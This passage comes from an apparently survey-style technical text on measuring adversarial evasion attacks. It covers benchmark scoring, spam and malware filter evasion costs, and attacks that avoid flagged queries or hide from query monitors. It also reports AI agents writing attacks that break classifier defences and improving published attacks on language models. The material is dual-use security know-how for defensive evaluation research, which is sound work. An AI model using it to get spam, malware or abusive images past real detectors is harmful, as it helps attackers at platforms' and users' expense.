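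Adding C changes the best distances to 1, 1, 2 and 2, and *ε*₀ drops to 2. The pool's total is now 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. A still gets 1 on the first input, so its score is 0.5. B gets 0 because none of its distances is below 2. A now ranks above B, although neither attack has changed.

The reversal comes from the lower limit, not from the stronger pool. If *ε*₀ had stayed at 4, the pool would get 10, and A and B would score 0.5 and 0.6. An evaluator could therefore prevent reversals by fixing the limit in advance, but would have to justify the choice.

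Because the limit depends only on the hardest input, one unusual image can also make very different attacks get similar scores. Suppose we compare only A and B, and add a fifth input on which both need a change of 100. The limit rises to 100, and their scores become 0.995 and 0.997. Both look almost perfect, though A still needs a change 50% larger than B's on two of the inputs.

This matters for AttackBench because it is a public leaderboard that accepts new attacks. When a new attack improves on the pool, the other attacks' scores have to be recalculated. An older attack can then lose points or change rank even if its code is unchanged. Large score changes are less likely with over 100 implementations in the pool than with two, but a better result on the hardest image is enough to move the limit.

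### What AttackBench found

Cinà and colleagues tested all 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, one undefended and four with different defences. They then ran 35 of the implementations on four classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The table gives the attack with the highest global optimality for each norm, with its score in percent.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
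|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | σ-zero, 99.8 |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 98.0 |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9 | DDN, 98.6 |
| L-infinity | APGDt, 97.6 | APGDt, 99.2 |

No attack reached 100%, so the pool beat every individual attack, and an evaluator who runs several attacks will assess a classifier more accurately than one who runs only the best attack. The ImageNet scores are higher, but the pools there were smaller for every norm except L0 (under L2, for example, 9 implementations instead of 42). A smaller pool is easier to match, which may explain part of the difference, although the team had dropped only implementations that did poorly on CIFAR-10.

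Optimality distinguishes attacks that have the same success rate. With no limit on the size of the changes, σ-zero and an older attack, PGD-ℓ0, both fooled the CIFAR-10 classifiers on 100% of images. σ-zero had an optimality score of 98.4%, while PGD-ℓ0 scored 66.7% because it needed larger changes.

However, the average over classifiers can hide large differences between them. Under L1, Cinà and colleagues list scores between 74% and 90% for one version of the FAB attack on four of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, but only 2% on the fifth, whose defence works by making gradients unhelpful. FAB still fooled that classifier on 96% of images, but it needed far larger changes than the best attacks did. Its average of about 67% is below four of the five scores and far above the other. APGDt has a better average, at 85.4%, but it scored only 68% on the classifier where FAB scored 90%, so someone testing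 a similar classifier would do better with FAB.

Some of the detailed results don't fit the formula. One implementation of APGD made a single forward pass and no backward passes on the undefended classifier, and its success rate was 5.2%. Its score should be close to 0 under the formula, but its listed L2 score is 66.2%. Several other implementations with very low success rates have similarly high scores. This looks like an error in how the benchmark handles failed attacks. It should matter less at the top of the ranking, where most attacks succeed on nearly every image.

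### The same attack in different libraries

Researchers usually take an attack from a software library, where someone else may have rewritten the original code. AttackBench tests each version separately, and the differences between versions of the same attack can be larger than those between different attacks.

The original version of APGD scored 90.9% under L1 on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. On one defended classifier, the original scored 97% and ART's version 3%. Cinà and colleagues traced the drop to ART's version starting the search from five random points at each budget instead of one. The extra starts use up the 2,000 passes before the attack can try smaller budgets.

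The setting isn't quite a bug, because the extra starts might help an attacker with more computing power. The low score results from how the setting interacts with the limit on passes. But an evaluator who used ART's version with its default settings and the same limit would greatly overestimate how large a change the classifier can withstand.

A rewritten attack can outperform the original code. On ImageNet, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 95.9% under L2 and 97% under L-infinity, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. The two versions use different loss functions, which guide the search by measuring how close the classifier is to making a mistake. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors. One attack crashes unless its starting points fool the classifier on every image, and another crashes on certain labels.

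In their 2025 follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues discuss the consequences for robustness testing. The EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk AI systems, and a company might try to meet them by showing that its model withstands known attacks. If the test uses a poor implementation of an attack, the model could pass and still be easy to fool. They advise evaluators to check an implementation carefully before using it, because small details such as the number of restarts can greatly change the result. A high optimality score is good evidence that an implementation works as intended, at least on classifiers like those in the benchmark.

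### Adding computing time to the budget

AttackBench records how long each attack runs, but its optimality score leaves time out. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, instead count time as part of the attacker's budget:

budget used = size of the change + *θ* × computing time.

The weight *θ* sets how much time matters compared with distance. At *θ* = 0 only distance counts, as in most studies. The researchers tried values up to 2. The right value depends on the attacker. An attacker who must alter network traffic as it passes cares about speed, while one preparing a single file may have days.

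They also built their pool differently, by splitting well-known attacks into interchangeable parts. The parts were four loss functions, three ways to pick out influential features, three norms, four rules for taking steps, and two optional extras, such as starting from a random change. Every combination is an attack, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, 568 of them new.

No single attack was best at every budget, so the researchers defined the Pareto Ensemble Attack, a hypothetical attack that does as well at each budget as the best of the 576 attacks. They scored each real attack by the area between its curve of accuracy against budget and the Pareto Ensemble Attack's. A smaller area is better.

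The Pareto Ensemble Attack is a weaker reference than AttackBench's pool, because it picks one attack per budget instead of one per input. Suppose that, at some budget, attack A fools a classifier on half of the inputs and attack B fools it on the other half. The classifier's accuracy is then 50% under the Pareto Ensemble Attack and 0% under AttackBench's pool.

But adding an attack can't reverse the order of two others as long as the range of budgets stays the same. In the four-input example, with budgets from 0 to 4, adding C raises A's area from 0.5 to 1.25 and B's from 0.25 to 1. Both areas grow by 0.75, so B stays ahead.

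Sheatsley and colleagues ranked the attacks on seven datasets: three of images, two of network intrusions, one of phishing pages and one of malware. They then measured how similar the rankings were.

Under L-infinity, the rankings for the two intrusion datasets agreed almost perfectly. Rankings on CIFAR-10 had little in common with those on any other dataset, whatever the norm. Giving more weight to time gradually made the rankings for different datasets less alike. Rankings also differed between norms, especially between L0 and L-infinity.

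The most striking change in rankings came from defending the classifier. The ten best L2 attacks on an ordinary MNIST classifier, ignoring time, had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on a version trained to resist attacks. Someone who chose an attack for its results on undefended classifiers could therefore have picked one of the worst for testing a defence.

These experiments also show why a whole curve is a better reference than a single target. On MNIST, two known attacks, DeepFool and FAB, sharply reduced accuracy with very small L2 changes but never got it below 1%. They ranked 136th and 137th out of 192 by the budget needed to reach that target, even though the researchers considered them clearly superior on the curves.

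### The best attack known and the best attack possible

An optimality score compares an attack with the best results in the pool, so a score of 95% does not mean "within 5% of the best possible". In the example of A and B without C, suppose the true smallest changes were half of the pooled ones, at 0.5, 1, 1 and 2. Measured against these, *ε*₀ would be 2. B's score would fall from 0.857 to 0, while A would score 0.286 and rank first. If the pool is far from the true minimum, an evaluator can therefore get the order of two attacks wrong as well as their scores.

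Sheatsley and colleagues accept that their scores are relative to the attacks they considered, and their results show that a pool of well-known attacks can leave out much stronger ones. To bring an MNIST classifier's accuracy below 1%, the best of their L2 attacks needed half the distance that the CW attack did. The best new combination needed 41% less distance than the best of the known attacks under L0, and 8% less under L-infinity. These improvements all came from recombining parts that other researchers had already published, so a new idea might have done better still.

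The main evidence on the other side is Marro and Lombardi's experiment, in which a pool of known attacks came within about 5% of the exact distance on average. This is good evidence for small networks with ordinary or standard defensive training, but much weaker evidence for large networks or for defences designed to mislead attacks, because nobody has the exact distances needed to repeat the experiment on them.

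Similar attacks may fail on the same inputs, so a large pool isn't necessarily a good one. The 102 implementations in AttackBench are versions of only about 20 attacks, all of which use gradients. If a defence hides the useful gradients, many of them could miss the same small change, and so could the pool. When Marro and Lombardi removed attacks from their pool, they found that the choice of attacks mattered more than the number. Dropping random noise and a single-step attack barely changed how well the pool's distances predicted the exact ones.

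Even when exact tools can't find the smallest change that fools a classifier, they can narrow the range it lies in. Suppose a tool proves that no change of up to 6/255 fools a classifier on some image, and the best attack needs 8/255. The smallest change lies between the two, so the attack's change is at most a third larger than necessary. But if the tool can only rule out changes of up to 1/255, the attack's change could be nearly eight times as large as necessary.

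No good pool of attacks exists yet for malware. AttackBench covers only images, though its designers think the method would extend to malware. Sheatsley and colleagues included malware data, but they altered the numbers describing each program without checking whether a working program could have those numbers.

Distance is also a poor measure of success against malware filters, so a pool of attacks would have to be scored by evasions instead. One could fix the permitted changes and the number of tries, then count the files that at least one attack gets past the detector. In the malware tests by McFadden and colleagues, REPLICANT got 90.2% of files past the detector DRMD, and APG got 25.2% past it. The pooled rate is at least 90.2%, and APG achieved at most 28% of it. Unlike a distance, a success rate has a known limit of 100%, so later attacks can't reduce APG's share of the pooled rate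 on this test below 25.2%.

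## What the attack costs the attacker

A change to an email or a file matters to an attacker only if it costs something, for instance because disguised spam brings in fewer sales. Attackers also pay for test inputs, computing and skilled work. If all of these costs have a price, one can add them up and compare the total with what a successful evasion is worth.

### When a disguise is worth its price

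Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which the filter and the spammer each try to maximise a payoff. A delivered message is worth more to the spammer than a blocked one, by an amount Δ*U*. Changing message *x* into *x′* costs *W*(*x*, *x′*). Of all the versions of *x* that the filter would deliver, the one that costs least is the minimum cost camouflage, MCC(*x*). If the filter blocks *x*, the spammer's best strategy is to

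send MCC(*x*) if *W*(*x*, MCC(*x*)) < Δ*U*, and otherwise leave *x* unchanged.

Suppose a spam filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above 3. The message "cheap pills today" totals 6, so the spammer has to lower the total by at least 3. Replacing a word with a neutral one removes the original word's weight but loses the spammer some sales.

| Word | Weight | Cost of replacing it (hundredths of a cent per message) |
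|---|---|---|
| cheap | 2 | 2 |
| pills | 3 | 6 |
| today | 1 | 0.5 |

Replacing "pills" would be enough, at a cost of 6. Replacing "cheap" and "today" removes as much weight for 2.5, the lowest cost of any disguise. The spammer uses this disguise if a delivered message is worth 4, for a gain of 1.5, but not if it is worth only 2.

If the company lowers the threshold to 2, the spammer has to remove a weight of 4, and the cheapest way is to replace "pills" and "today" at a cost of 6.5. That is more than the 4 a delivered message is worth, so the spammer gives up. An experimenter who ignored costs would report that the attack evades the filter at both thresholds, although no spammer with these costs would use it at the stricter one.

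Dalvi and colleagues tested the rule on 481 spam messages, with a delivered message worth 20 to the spammer. The filter missed 94 of the messages unaltered, all 481 when the spammer could add words at a cost of 1 each, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms at the same cost. These results depend on the assumed value of 20, the only one the researchers tried. A spammer who earned 5 per message could profitably make only a few changes, and some messages would probably have needed more.

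### Minimal adversarial cost

The spammer in that experiment knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, assumed an attacker who knows which features the filter may use, has one message that it blocks and one that it delivers, and can learn more only by sending test messages. They defined the minimal adversarial cost of a detector *c* under a cost function *a* as

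MAC(*c*, *a*) = the minimum of *a*(*x*) over all inputs *x* that *c* labels harmless.

In the three-word example, the minimal adversarial cost is 2.5 with the threshold at 3 and 6.5 with the threshold at 2. Its definition doesn't involve any particular attack. It measures how hard the detector is to evade, given the message and the cost assigned to each change. If the cost of a change is its size, the minimal adversarial cost is the size of the smallest change that evades the detector.

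Two other quantities describe the attack: the factor *k* by which the cost of its result may exceed the minimum, and the number of queries, or test inputs, it needs. A disguise with a cost of 3 when the minimum is 2.5 is within a factor of 1.2. Lowd and Meek call a family of detectors *k*-learnable if some algorithm always gets within a factor *k* of the minimum using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the length of the numbers that describe the detector and the two starting messages.

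*k* compares an attack with the true minimum, so a new attack can't change the scores of old ones, as it can with AttackBench's optimality score. But evaluators can use *k* only where they can compute that minimum, as with a linear filter.

Lowd and Meek's first result covers linear filters whose features can take any numerical value, when the cost of a change is proportional to its size. For any *ε* above zero, an attacker can use polynomially many queries to find a way past the filter that costs at most 1 + *ε* times the minimum.

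The proof first shows how to estimate the filter's weights. The attacker turns the blocked message into the delivered one, one feature at a time, until a change in some feature flips the label. Adjusting that feature by repeated halving gives a message almost exactly on the filter's threshold. The attacker can then estimate another feature's weight from how far it has to move before the label changes.

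The attacker then needs to change only one feature, the one with the most weight per unit of cost. If lowering the score by 12 costs 6 with one feature and 4 with another, splitting the reduction between them costs between 4 and 6.

An attacker can't keep changing the best feature when features are either present or absent, like the words in an email. Lowd and Meek proved that for linear filters with such features, it is NP-complete even to decide whether a given word can ever affect the label. But the attacker can find a good disguise without knowing this for every word. If all changes count equally, these filters are 2-learnable, meaning that a polynomial number of queries is enough to find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

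The algorithm starts with a message that the filter delivers and finds the differences between it and the one the attacker wants to send. It keeps undoing these changes, or replacing two with one, as long as the filter still delivers the result. When it stops, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If it had more, some change in the smallest set that gets past the filter would lower the score by more than two of the current changes combined, and the algorithm would have replaced those two with it.

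### The spam experiment

Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages and set each to block 10% of legitimate mail. Each word the simulated spammer added or disguised raised the attack's cost by 1. The spammer could use a dictionary of 23,000 words, its 1,000 most common words, or 1,000 of its words chosen at random. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The table omits the random list because its results were similar to those for the common words.

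| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median *k* | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |

The attack never exceeded the minimum by more than 50%, although the theory allows 100%. These figures leave out the 16.3% of runs on naive Bayes and the 27.6% on maximum entropy in which the attack never found a word that changed the label. Omitting failures makes *k* look better, just as it does an average distance.

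With the full dictionary, the attack needed 23 words against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy, but *k* was almost the same. The attack did about equally well on both filters, and it needed fewer words against maximum entropy because that filter was easier to evade. Someone who looked only at the number of words would wrongly conclude that the attack did better against maximum entropy.

Restricting the spammer to common words cut the number of queries against naive Bayes by a factor of ten but increased the number of words needed for the disguise from 23 to 34. Yet *k* improved slightly, presumably because Lowd and Meek computed the minimum using only the permitted words. An attack can therefore have an excellent *k* and still require many changes if its set of permitted changes is poor.

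In 2010 Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended these results in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*. They studied detectors that divide inputs into two sets, at least one of which is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Examples include linear filters and detectors that accept anything within a certain distance of normal network traffic. Their algorithms also get close to the minimum with polynomially many queries, without reconstructing the detector's boundary. Neural networks usually divide inputs in more complicated ways, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them.

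### Paying once or paying every time

A disguise costs the spammer something each time, whereas the spammer pays for the search only once. If the search costs *S* and the spammer then sends *N* disguised messages, the attack earns

profit = *N* × (Δ*U* − *W*) − *S*.

In the three-word example, each disguised message gains the spammer 0.015 cents. If the search cost $300, the spammer would have to send two million messages to break even. If the filter learned to block the disguise after one million, the spammer would lose money, even though the attack had a 100% success rate until then.

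The number of queries matters a great deal when the attacker has to run a new search for each image, as in most of the attacks below, but less when the attacker can reuse the result.

### Queries that raise an alarm

Researchers who attack image classifiers without access to their internals usually try to use as few queries as possible. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this count misses much of the cost when the target is a security filter. A social network may accept a thousand holiday photographs without complaint but suspend an account after a few images that its filter blocks. A flagged query is one that the detector labels malicious, whatever the image really shows. They propose the formula

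cost = *Q*_total × *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged × *c*_flagged,

where *Q*_total counts all queries, including flagged ones, *c*₀ is the base cost of any query, and *c*_flagged is the extra penalty for a flagged one.

They counted both kinds of query for four existing attacks on an ImageNet classifier, treating each image's original label as the one that raises an alarm. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10.

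| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |

The attacks rank the same by total queries and by flagged queries, so the penalty can change the gaps between them but not their order. OPT makes over twice as many queries as Boundary, but only 29% more flagged ones.

The ranking of attacks can change when one is designed to avoid flagged queries. Many of these attacks repeatedly search between an accepted image and a blocked one for the point where the label changes. With 10,000 possible positions, repeatedly halving the range takes about 14 queries, roughly half of them flagged. Moving one position at a time from the accepted side can take up to 10,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Taking large steps and then small ones takes at most about 200 queries, two of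 them flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues used such searches to build "stealthy" versions of the attacks. Stealthy HopSkipJump made 1.56 times fewer flagged queries than the original but about 1,419 times as many unflagged ones. Applied to the table, these ratios give about 611 flagged queries and 1.13 million in total. If *r* is the penalty divided by the base cost, the two versions cost the same when

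1,752 + 953*r* = 1,134,000 + 611*r*,

which gives an *r* of about 3,300. Below that, the original is cheaper, and above it, the stealthy version is. The figure is approximate because it comes from medians.

Debenedetti and colleagues used the published rules of two social networks to estimate how many times more a flagged query costs than an unflagged one in practice. Meta restricted accounts for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, and let users upload 1,000 photographs to an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. From these limits, they guessed that the ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000. The break-even point lies inside that range, so the estimate doesn't show which version would be cheaper.

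The answer is clearer for RayS, an attack that limits the largest change to any pixel. Debenedetti and colleagues ran it against a commercial detector of adult images. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, while the stealthy version needed 311, with 79 flagged. The stealthy version therefore makes 86 more queries but triggers 93 fewer flags, so it costs less overall whenever the penalty for a flag is more than 0.92 times the base cost of a query. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, the original would need about 25 accounts per image and the stealthy version about 12.

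An attack that makes fewer flagged queries and fewer unflagged queries than another costs less, whatever the price of each kind. On ImageNet, for example, another version of RayS made 1.77 times fewer flagged queries than the original and 8% fewer unflagged ones.

### Attacks that adjust to the price

In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) objected that the stealthy attacks ignore the cost of unflagged queries. They built attacks that take the cost ratio, *c*\*, as a setting. This is the full cost of a flagged query divided by the cost of an unflagged one, so it equals *r* + 1. When *c*\* is 1, their search halves the interval as usual, and as *c*\* rises, it takes smaller steps from the accepted side. When *c*\* is 1,000, ordinary halving costs about 2.5 times as much as their search.

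The paper also tests four existing attacks at different price ratios. For one image classifier, the table gives the median L2 distance each attack reached within a fixed total cost, where a smaller distance means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Ratio 2, budget 10,000 | Ratio 100, budget 150,000 | Ratio 1,000, budget 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGBA | 1.21 | 2.22 | 9.97 |
| HopSkipJump | 2.24 | 4.66 | 23.72 |
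| GeoDA | 2.80 | 4.02 | 10.80 |
| SurFree | 4.09 | 5.21 | 17.49 |

HopSkipJump falls from second place to last as the cost of a flagged query rises, but the budgets don't rise in proportion. If half the queries are flagged, the first budget covers about 6,700 queries and the last about 500. HopSkipJump may therefore do badly in the last column because it makes slow progress at first, not because it has more queries flagged than the other attacks.

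Adjusting HopSkipJump to the price ratio reduced the distance only slightly at a ratio of 2, from 2.24 to 2.13, but by almost half at 1,000, from 23.72 to 12.28. The adjusted attacks also beat Stealthy HopSkipJump at ratios of 10,000 and 100,000, and even when only flagged queries counted. The break-even ratio of 3,300 thus comes from comparing two attacks that newer ones have outperformed.

Salmani and colleagues also worked out the costs for X, formerly Twitter, and reached a different price ratio between flagged and unflagged queries. They assumed that an attacker needs a new account after ten violations or after 2,400 posts. A flagged query therefore uses up a tenth of an account and an unflagged one uses up 1/2,400, so the ratio is only 240. A stealthy attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones would use up 10 accounts for the flagged queries and about 400 for the unflagged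 ones. Debenedetti and colleagues, who looked at the same daily limit, got a higher ratio partly because they let an attacker keep using an account for several days.

### What the two counts leave out

A defender can also look for suspicious patterns among queries, including those that the detector accepts. Attacks tend to send many nearly identical images in a row. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, tested this defense against Square, an attack that makes random changes to an image. Square fooled an undefended image classifier in all 100 trials, using an average of 63 queries. When a program called Blacklight compared each query with the last 50, Square fooled the classifier before being detected in only 24 trials.

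An attacker can hide from a program that monitors queries by sending unrelated images between the attack queries. Eykholt and colleagues found that this works almost every time if the gaps are long enough. However, the extra queries take time or money, and the program catches an attacker who guesses too short a gap. Stealthy HopSkipJump's million unflagged queries would probably look very suspicious under such monitoring, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge their formula doesn't cover.

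Even flagged queries can have no consequences for the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues describe two people who defrauded China's tax system in 2018 by using a modified phone to feed faked images to a facial recognition app. They could apparently try as often as they liked without penalty, so neither the total number of queries nor the number flagged would be a good measure of the attack's burden on them.

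Laboratory query counts may also be too low. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that attacks are less effective against commercial cloud services than research papers suggest, some of which reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Debenedetti and colleagues identified one reason for such gaps, which is that real services expect images with whole-number colour values, whereas many attacks rely on much finer adjustments. RayS needed 172 flagged queries to reach a distance of 32/255 on the commercial detector, whereas on ImageNet it had reached 8/255 with 244.

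Under the formula, a transfer attack has zero cost if the attacker never tests anything on the real detector, even though the attacker still has to obtain a substitute model and attack it.

### Computing time

Computing is often a small part of an attack's cost. Debenedetti and colleagues' attacks took between twelve hours and more than three days to process 500 images on a single graphics card. If renting the card cost $1 an hour, computing would cost between about 2 cents and a little more than 14 cents per image. That difference would matter little to an attacker who also needed a dozen new accounts for each image.

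Running time on the attacker's own machine can affect how attacks compare. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should take it into account, and find that some attacks can then achieve notably higher success rates. A fast attack that looks weak after 1,000 queries may compare well with a slow one if both run for an hour.

Nasr and colleagues attacked the model that sorts files for Gmail's malware scanners, varying how many candidate changes the attack examined at each step. Examining more changes used more computation and made the attack stronger, but beyond a certain point the gains became small. Evaluators can't tell whether an attack has reached that point if they measure its success rate at only one amount of computation.

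### Skilled work

Many attacks in the research literature require the attacker to compute gradients, but criminals seem to manage without them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, reports the phishing study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, in which people had tried to evade a commercial detector with simple edits such as cropping and blurring. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the similar point that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to avoid detection in a network intrusion.

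This fits Dalvi and colleagues' rule, since an attacker has no reason to pay for an expert if cropping a logo is enough. But the phishing study covered only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, so it would have missed any that the detector confidently accepted, and a good gradient attack might produce such pages. The study is therefore stronger evidence that attackers use simple tricks than that they don't use attacks that require an expert.

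AI agents are reducing the skilled work an attack requires. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the code of published defences for image classifiers and asked them to write attacks. An attack counted as successful if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half. The best agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of 51 defences in their original research code. Another agent broke 18 of 24 defences that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises. Old software was a particular obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow library.

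Running the agent cost between $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1. The cost per broken defence is more informative. It was about $3 to $4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broke six or nine of the 51 original defences (the paper gives both numbers), and about $64 with o1, which broke three. These figures leave out the researchers' work in building the agent, which mattered a lot, since general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences.

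These models are now well out of date, so the 21% figure doesn't show what agents can do today. In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved on more than 30 published attacks on language models, mostly by recombining and tuning them. *Claudini* also warns that comparing a new attack with untuned older ones can exaggerate its novelty. Some of the differences between published attacks may therefore reflect how much each one was tuned, and tuning now takes much less effort.

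### Reporting counts instead of prices

All these prices vary by place and time. Two teams studied the same platform's posting limit, and one got a ratio of 240 while the other got at least 1,000. A platform can change its rules overnight, and a new AI model can cut the cost of a week of expert work to a few dollars.

The value of a disguise also changes as the filter adapts. Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer and a filter that took turns adapting to each other. Words that made spam look legitimate stopped working once the retrained filter had seen them in spam. After the spammer dropped them, they began to work again. The filter's payoff kept moving between two values.

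Debenedetti and colleagues report the numbers of total and flagged queries and let readers supply the cost of each. With both counts for two attacks, a reader can work out which attack is cheaper on a given platform, or how large the penalty for a flagged query must be to change the order. An attack that is lower on both counts is cheaper whatever the costs are.

The attacks of Salmani and colleagues make different queries depending on the price ratio, so counts measured at a ratio of 100 don't show what the attack would do at 10,000. For attacks like these, researchers would have to report a pair of counts at each of several ratios.

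The total number of queries an attack needs across many inputs depends on the mean per input, not the median, because a few difficult inputs can account for much of the total. With the full dictionary, the median run of Lowd and Meek's attack on naive Bayes took 261,000 queries, but the longest took almost 6.5 million.

Labour is the hardest cost to report. Carlini and colleagues encourage anyone using AutoAdvExBench to state the number of failed attempts, the running time and the computing costs, which would let others estimate what an agent's work costs. But papers rarely say how many hours people spent designing and tuning an attack, and without that number nobody can work out the cost of building a similar one.

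## What the attacker must know, and whether the attack carries over to other detectors

An attacker with plenty of money and skill may still know little about the detector. If two attacks get the same files past the same filter at the same cost, the one that needs less information is stronger, because more people can use it and keeping the detector secret does less to stop it. But there is no common unit for this information, and often nobody can say which of two attacks needs less.

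### Why levels of knowledge don't form a ladder

An attacker may have any combination of the detector's features, training data, parameters and feedback, so attacks can't always be ranked by what they need. An attack that needs only the features needs less than one that needs the features and the training data. But an attack that needs the training data can't be ranked against one that needs the parameters, because having one doesn't generally give the attacker the other. An attacker with the data can train a similar model, though usually not an identical one, and an attacker with the parameters can compute any file's score but can't in general recover the training files.

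*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) describes an attacker by whether they know a lot or a little about the features (F), the training data (T) and the classification algorithm (C). That gives eight scenarios and 28 pairs of scenarios. In 19 pairs, one attacker knows everything the other does and more. The other nine pairs, such as FT and FC, can't be ranked because each attacker knows something the other doesn't. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order.

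Fenaux and Kerschbaum make the rule more precise. In their game between attacker and defender, the attacker's knowledge is a set of "oracles", each an imaginary source of one kind of information. One oracle dominates another if the attacker could quickly compute the second's answers from the first's. A model's parameters dominate its scores, because anyone who has the parameters can run the model. Its scores dominate its labels, because the label is just the class with the highest score. Neither the scores nor the exact architecture (the layout of the network) dominates the other, because neither can be worked out from the other alone. Their oracles also cover how the defender trained the model and any added defence.

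The usual labels hide some of these differences. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) uses "white-box" for attackers who know a security detector's model completely but not its defences, and "transparent-box" for those who know both. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives white-box attackers any additional information they need. "Black-box" can be just as imprecise. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reviews a black-box attack that disguises the traffic of infected computers, and notes that it assumes access to half of the target's training data.

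### Attacking a PDF filter with partial knowledge

Šrndić and Laskov measured how much each kind of knowledge helped an attacker evade PDFRATE, the online detector of malicious PDFs that EvadeHC later attacked. PDFRATE is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". Its designers had described 135 of its 202 features. Šrndić and Laskov could change 68 of those 135, but could only increase 33 of the 68.

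The experiment started with 100 malicious files from PDFRATE's training data, all but three of which scored 100%. The attacker prepared each attack offline and sent PDFRATE only the finished files, and so got no feedback while preparing them. A separate analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

One attack, mimicry, gives a malicious file the feature values of a harmless one. It tries 30 harmless files and keeps the version that scores best on the attacker's own detector. The other, GD-KDE, follows the gradient of a substitute model while staying close to known harmless files. A random forest has no gradient, so Šrndić and Laskov ran GD-KDE only in the scenarios where the attacker didn't know the algorithm and trained an SVM instead. Attackers without the original training data used about 10,000 PDFs from other sources.

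| What the attacker knew besides the features | Median score after mimicry (%) | Median score after GD-KDE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more (F) | 42 | 34 |
| Algorithm (FC) | 37 | – |
| Training data (FT) | no figure given | 29 |
| Algorithm and training data (FTC) | 28 | – |

Knowing both the training data and the algorithm lowered the median score after mimicry by 14 points. Switching from mimicry to GD-KDE lowered it by 8 points without any more knowledge. GD-KDE with only the training data brought the median score within a point of what mimicry achieved with both the data and the algorithm. GD-KDE is the stronger attack here by the rule that an attack is stronger if it needs less information.

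These figures are scores, so the number of files that get through depends on the score above which PDFRATE blocks a file. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the altered files would have got through in every test except mimicry by an attacker who knew only the features. With a threshold of 20%, PDFRATE would have blocked more than half of them in every test.

Šrndić and Laskov concluded that knowledge of the features mattered most. But every attacker in their experiment had this knowledge, because the two researchers knew of no good way to attack without it. EvadeHC later succeeded without it by using random edits and the detector's responses, so those responses can apparently replace knowledge of the features.

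### What can replace knowledge of the model

Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers on attacks against image classifiers and compared the results of the most relevant ones. Information about the model had the largest effect on success. Attackers without it could still make up much of the difference if they had the training data and knew how the defender had trained the model, because they could then train good substitute models.

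On undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best transfer attack, AEG, succeeded on 92.6% of images on average, compared with 99.96% for the best attack that used the classifiers' parameters. Another transfer attack, BIA, had neither the training data nor similar data and succeeded on only 47.2%. This suggests that the data matter a lot, but BIA's designers had tested it on their own classifier, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider that result unreliable.

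They also found that papers on transfer attacks tend not to state that the attacker knows the training method. A reader may then think an attack needs almost no information when it needs quite a lot.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum report that AEG did about as well on defended classifiers as attacks that used the parameters. They give its average success rate as 47.5%, though the five results they list average 42.5%. That is close to the 42.1% for A³, which used the parameters, but the two attacks were tested on different classifiers, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. A³ raised the error rate by about 30 percentage points on average. AEG raised it only from 12.9% to 21.6% on the classifier that resisted it best. A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same defended models.

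### Success on the source and success on the target

In a transfer attack, the source is the model the attacker works on, and the target is the detector that the altered inputs have to get past. The transfer rate is

(altered inputs that fool both source and target) ÷ (altered inputs that fool the source).

As with any success rate, an evaluator should leave out inputs that the target already mislabelled before the attack.

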